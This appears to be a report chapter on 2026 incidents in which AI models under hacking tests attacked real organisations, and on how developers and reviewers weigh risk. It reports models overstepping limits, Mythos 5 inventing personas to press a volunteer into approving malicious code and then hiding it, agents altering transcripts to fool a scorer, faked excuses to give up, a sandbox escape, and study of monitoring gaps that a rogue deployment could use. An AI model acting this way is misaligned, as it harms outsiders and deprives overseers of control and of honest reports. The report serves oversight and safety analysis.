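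A model may behave worse when it recognises a hacking test, although developers usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, as Fable 5.2 did in peralice's experiment. This makes it hard to tell whether newer models are safer. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Anthropic would have to connect them to the real internet to find out what they would do there.

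### The British case, and those at Meta and Google

AISI connected its test to the internet on purpose, so that models could download the tools they needed and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

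In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the volunteers who ran the project, invented several people, and used them to press one volunteer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Anthropic found no concealment in its own four incidents, but the same model could evidently conceal its actions in other circumstances.

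Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. A hacking test had turned into an attempt at harmful manipulation, aimed at someone who, like the Reddit users in the Zurich experiment, had never agreed to take part. The volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided. The agents' activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and shut everything down within about an hour.

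Meta and Google had incidents more like Anthropic's. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's to a configuration error. A news report quoted by Willison (2026) says that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May, in a test run by Irregular. Irregular was also involved in Meta's case. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* links it to an OpenAI incident too, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. In a statement reported by Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that there had been no "sandbox escape". That is a fair description of a model using a connection that somebody had left open, though the companies were still hacked.

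### Tasks that could not be finished

Most of these models reached outside systems after getting stuck. The research model's target had been switched off, and Opus 4.6 had disabled its own target. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task seem impossible to complete within the rules. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

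Opus 4.6 tried to end the run eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from doing so. When Anthropic later gave the research model a way to abandon a broken task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its target.

Letting a model stop when it judges a task impossible is a simple precaution, but it complicates the measurements described in earlier sections. The model could easily use this option to underperform, so testers would have to check whether the task really was impossible. Anthropic has seen a mild form of this behavior in training. In about 19% of the episodes it flagged for biased reasoning in Mythos 5, the model made up an excuse for giving up.

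### What developers changed

Anthropic paused its hacking tests and resumed them under new rules, set out in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Outside testers must normally keep the test environment offline, confirm this before each evaluation, and check that the task has a solution. They must also watch each run live and end it if the model goes out of bounds. For its own tests, Anthropic added a filter that blocks escape attempts before they take effect.

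One of the smaller changes, aimed directly at the simulation problem, requires testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if the containment fails and the claim turns out to be false. This would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, which responded well to being told what was off limits. With Mythos 5, a reminder of the limits stopped the model in 90% of re-runs when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier, so a single line at the start of a day-long run may not do much.

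More careful wording of the instructions would also have helped less at OpenAI, where Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and testing of its more capable models that use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

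That estimate assumes somebody would have acted. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents using a message board to move through its network, and that the staff on duty decided not to stop the test. The 30-minute rule is a sensible response because it makes stopping the default.

Anthropic also wants testers to check each environment by asking the model to break out of it, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sealed environment, which could contain the model if it escapes the first. In an earlier test, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a similar instruction, and the model reached the internet and messaged the researcher in charge, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026).

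AISI is limiting what its test networks can reach and will now require a reason for any internet access, at some cost in realism.

### The response from governments

In August, the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter calling for federal testing standards and requirements for containment and disclosure. The letter described configuration errors of this kind as "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

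The European Commission might act under an existing law. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as soon as that month.

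Some lawyers argue that the incidents fall outside the EU's AI Act, which exempts research, testing and development on a model before a company puts it on the market. However, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers for a developer could say that it had planned a laboratory exercise and that an accident does not change what kind of test it was. The Commission could answer that a model attacking a real company is operating in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended. The exemption may be harder for OpenAI to claim, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack on Hugging Face, appears to have been on the market already.

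The argument matters for other developers too, because they test their most capable models before release, often with the usual safeguards turned off. If the exemption covers that testing even when it goes wrong, the Act would not apply to some of the riskiest work developers do.

### Why nobody knows how often this happens

The incidents leave little doubt that containment fails in practice, both through flaws models find and through mistakes people make, but they don't give a failure rate. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Averaging the two figures would be meaningless because AISI's models had internet access from the start, while most of Anthropic's runs probably never encountered an open connection.

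The number of companies involved is also a poor measure of how widespread these incidents are. Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents in tests connected with Irregular, so their cases may largely reflect problems at one supplier. Other incidents may be missing from the count. Anthropic searched its records only because OpenAI had disclosed a breach, and its first search overlooked a case. Meta told Fortune (2026) in August that it was still investigating and would publish a full account.

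The records may be unreliable. Agents in the OpenAI case worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and Wijk and colleagues found small alterations of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the benchmark's scorer, but the same trick could hide an incident from anyone searching the transcripts later.

### From hacking tests to replication tests

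None of these exercises tested self-replication, and Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents it disclosed in July. But Mythos 5 did attempt some of the tasks that AISI had simulated in RepliBench. To open an account with PyPI, it looked for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for one. It failed to get either, found another way to register, and published its software more than 1,300 actions after deciding to. This is a single case, but it suggests the model is inefficient at such tasks and very persistent.

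The cryptographer Matthew Green sees a closer connection in OpenAI's message board, where agents picked up goals and methods from one another. In a passage quoted by Willison, he argues that if personal AI agents exchanged messages by email or in shared documents, the result would have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". Such a worm would spread instructions between running models without needing to copy their weights. It would therefore fall outside the usual definition of self-replication, and tests that look for copied models would miss it.

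The lesson about containment applies fairly directly to replication tests, which need the same sealed networks and may involve the same outside firms. Their instructions are riskier because spreading to new machines is the task itself, whereas the models in the 2026 incidents attacked outsiders while pursuing other tasks. In the laboratory replication tests published so far, the models that copied their own weights were mostly small open ones, which are less able than Mythos 5 to exploit a mistake in the set-up. That margin of safety will shrink as small models improve.

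A mistake would also have different consequences. In the 2026 incidents, the models themselves stayed on computers that their developers or testers controlled, so ending a run stopped the model behind the attack. If a model put a working copy of itself on a stranger's machine, that copy would keep running after the test run ended.

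## Risk reports and expert judgement where tests cannot settle the question

A developer that can't safely run a realistic test, or can't trust the score, still has to decide what to do with the model. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards because of a model ability that the company had not yet confirmed. By then, Anthropic had replaced many of its preset tests with long written arguments about risk, and the research organisation METR had examined unreleased models inside four companies.

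### OpenAI's precautions with Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model reaches that level if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a broad goal. A literal test of the second condition would mean letting Astra attack a real organisation.

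OpenAI had a few days of test results and some expert assessments, and reached its conclusion the night before publishing. It gave no scores or probability. It tightened security around Astra, paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet the new standard, and set monitors to read the model's reasoning whenever it worked as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and some safety organisations test the model.

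Over the next few weeks, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. But Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a component of web browsers, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

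That conclusion still involved some judgement. The threshold refers to "many" protected systems, while OpenAI's published examples come from browsers and one operating system. A model that can break into those can probably break into others, but this is an inference from the test results.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the company's first statement, and at first limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The release depended on a second judgement, that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests designed to get round its safety training, compared with 59% for Sol. In simulations of very hard hacking tasks, Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning, on which the company's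 monitors partly rely, reveals less than Sol's.

### When precaution works

The case for acting before there is proof comes down to comparing costs. Write $p$ for the probability that a model has reached a threshold, $c$ for the cost of the safeguards, and $H$ for the harm they would prevent if it has. The safeguards are worth adding when

$$pH > c, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{H}.$$

If the harm would be 100 times the cost of acting, a company should act on any probability above 1%. OpenAI has not said how low the probability must be for it to consider the Critical level ruled out.

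Precaution was practical in this case because OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra. It paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach and held back certain larger runs for longer, but it restarted the main run on 28 August. A company facing an indefinite halt would have a much larger $c$ and a strong incentive to decide that $p$ was small.

The approach also depends on a model scoring well on tests. OpenAI became worried because Astra's scores were high, and it would have had no such warning from a model that deliberately hid its hacking ability. A company also cannot treat a threshold as crossed if it has not set one, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has none for self-replication or persuasion.

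### Anthropic's move to written arguments

Anthropic had the same difficulty with biology. Its models now pass most of the quick, easy tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic calls this situation a "zone of ambiguity". It added the safeguards anyway, but found that, because it was uncertain itself, it had only a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

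Similarly, on 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required a case of that kind only for models over the threshold.

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy around this approach. For each of its four thresholds, the policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For the threshold on misaligned models, developers should argue that their AI systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. At first, the argument can rest mostly on what the models cannot do. As the models improve, Anthropic expects developers to add other evidence, such as restrictions on what the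 models can access, monitoring of their work, and signs that they are not inclined to deceive.

This is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Each report must set out the threat models, the test results, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why the benefits justify that risk. Some staff draft the report and others look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

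### The case that misaligned models are safe enough

Anthropic started with a smaller pilot, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which put the risk from the company's summer 2025 models at very low but "not fully negligible". The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) began its argument with what the company expected from its experience with earlier models. By August the argument was more elaborate, and the whole report ran to 186 pages.

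The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers eight ways a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe. One is "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", in which a model gets its own weights out of the company and keeps running. Self-replication is therefore part of the analysis, although no longer one of Anthropic's thresholds. Another of the eight is sandbagging, which here means that a model deliberately does poor work when researchers use it for safety research.

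Anthropic distinguishes "pervasive" misalignment, which appears in a broad range of situations and which testers would expect to see, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears in situations narrow enough for them to miss. It then makes eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as hiding their reasoning or disguising their actions.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
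3. Severe pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment.
7. The threat modelling is sufficient.
8. The risk that somebody has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

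The claims fit together in a sum. For each kind of misalignment $i$, Anthropic considers the probability that it exists, $P_i$, the harm it would do, $H_i$, and the share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent, $u_i$. The total risk is

$$R = \sum_i P_i H_i u_i.$$

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted the formula but doubted that it was much use, since nobody can measure the quantities in it. He was particularly doubtful about the sixth claim. If a model is misaligned in many situations and nobody has noticed, it has already got past the company's checks, so the safeguards may well fail too. If the chance of such misalignment is 1%, the expected loss is 0.1% of $H$ when safeguards would prevent 90% of the harm, but 0.8% when they would prevent only 20%.

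Much of the argument rests on the first claim, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that several others would fail without it. The main evidence for the claim is that the models did badly when testers checked whether they could conceal their reasoning and actions, but a model that was good at concealment might do badly on purpose. Mowshowitz takes some reassurance from evidence about the models' internal activity and thinks the claim is probably true for now. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that the models may have stronger covert capabilities and greater evaluation awareness than it believes. The argument still depends on the models being cooperative, though writing it out has made this easier to see.

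In February, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low. In April, it described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for earlier models. In August, it reasoned that its claims still pointed to a very low overall risk, but it raised the rating to low because it had become less certain. Mowshowitz agreed with that choice and added that the overall rating could not be lower anyway, because the eighth claim puts one part of the risk at "low".

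### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed several of these documents. In its review of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. But it thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests. It knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

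METR was harsher about the February Risk Report's section on automated research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, and METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

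In both reviews, METR's confidence came partly from what had happened since Anthropic released the model. People had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, and nobody had reported that it had automated a whole field of research. This evidence is useful, but a company can't have it when deciding whether to release a model. It will never exist for some models, such as the most capable one in the August report, which is known only as "Model 2" and is for use inside Anthropic.

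A third review, of the August report's misalignment section, came out in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They expect the terms of future reviews to be different.

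Anthropic's policy promises reviewers more freedom than that. But it requires a full external review only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. It had not done so for the August report by the time of publication, and Mowshowitz thought it should next time.

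Anthropic also included a review by Claude. One concern in the review, which Mowshowitz shares, was that a developer that knows what its tests measure may improve the measurements more than the model. The concern is sensible, but a review by Claude can't add much assurance that Claude is aligned.

Some facts would be hard for any reviewer to find without the company's help. Anthropic disclosed in August that the filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not covered its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report came out during that period. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but was won over, partly because Anthropic volunteered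 this sort of information.

### METR's study inside four companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR investigated whether AI agents working inside a company could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them, so it did not start from a company's own account.

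The podcaster Robert Wiblin (2026) gives a detailed account of the study, which Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led before they investigated the Hugging Face breach. METR considered whether models had the means, the motive and the opportunity. Ordinary tests of a model cover means and motive at most, because opportunity depends on the company's security.

METR thought a model could start a small rogue deployment simply to finish its work, with no long-term plan to escape. Training rewards models for appearing to finish a task, and on very hard tasks they often cheat. Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task. A model running out of computing power has a similar reason to take more. In one case, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular account to reach another AI model, found that the account had no credit left, and went online to find a free model instead.

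METR's David Rein studied the opportunity for rogue action by spending three weeks inside Anthropic, imagining that he was an evil version of Claude. Employees often let agents use the employees' own permissions, and Rein found gaps in the monitoring, at least one of which Anthropic closed within a day. He did not think the monitoring had a high chance of catching any particular rogue action, but a model would have to take many such actions to achieve much, and he expected the company to catch it within days or, at most, weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI also required two people to approve access to model weights, which would make it harder for a model to copy itself out. Because of Rein's visit, the evidence on opportunity is much more detailed for Anthropic than for the other three companies.

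The means were the weakest part. Models could start agents on computers that an employee was allowed to use, but made obvious mistakes when they tried to hide what they were doing. Rein described 16 strategies that would work against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that would not, and the company's best models could barely tell them apart. This is a clever proxy task because a model only has to recognise a good plan without carrying it out, but the test is small. Random guessing would get between 11 and 21 of the 32 right about 95% of the time, so a score near chance does not rule out modest skill.

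Another result is relevant to self-replication because a model that spreads without hacking would need money. Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could. It made no money in any of its four runs.

METR concluded that agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. Wiblin left out "plausibly" in his summary, but agreed that the agents could not yet keep one hidden from a serious investigation. The attack on Hugging Face two months later partly tested this assessment, since OpenAI failed to stop its agents despite an early alert. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so this was not quite the event METR described. Still, the attack suggests that METR was right to study a company's monitoring as well as its models, and that estimates of how soon people would step in can be too optimistic.

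METR planned to repeat the exercise later in the year. Its findings about means will soon be out of date, because they depend on models being poor at planning and judgement, and the companies are working hard to improve both.

### Judgement against preset thresholds

However, an outsider can check a score against a preset threshold more easily than a 186-page argument, and the company making the argument stands to lose most from an unfavourable conclusion. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which they call "grading its own homework". They also regret that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A pause would have shown the public that the company took a danger seriously, whereas a report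 that called the risk unacceptable and then justified releasing the model anyway would attract less attention.

Anthropic replies that the preset thresholds were less clear than they looked. Its biology tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Other tests have become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the August report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of AI research no longer separate one strong model from another. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is a similar case. When every new model passes a test, the result is easy to check but no longer provides much information.

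Williams and Freund acknowledge that the old system also gave the company a reason to find that no threshold had been crossed, because crossing one could mean very costly safeguards or a halt. The company was already exercising judgement on a matter in which it had an interest, though over a narrower question and with less explanation. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came round to it, because they would rather a company was honest about its constraints than left in place a promise it was unlikely to keep.

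These are good reasons for abandoning particular tests, but weaker ones for leaving the company to judge its own case, since Anthropic could keep the written arguments and still require an outside review of every report. Anthropic says no well-established organisations exist for this kind of work. Williams and Freund answer that the company could help create them, for instance by committing to work with them.

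OpenAI's decision on Astra combined the two approaches. Experts had to judge whether the model was at the Critical level, but OpenAI had published its definition of that level in advance, so outsiders could check the evidence against the definition and OpenAI's response against its policy. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned models is harder to use this way because it depends on whether sabotage leading to a catastrophe is "plausible".

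Mowshowitz no longer takes either kind of rule literally. He expects a company to change a threshold or find a reason to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as though it had crossed the threshold even if it technically hasn't. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases so far. But he would like them to honour a threshold even when they believe it shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model can usually find a reason why it doesn't.
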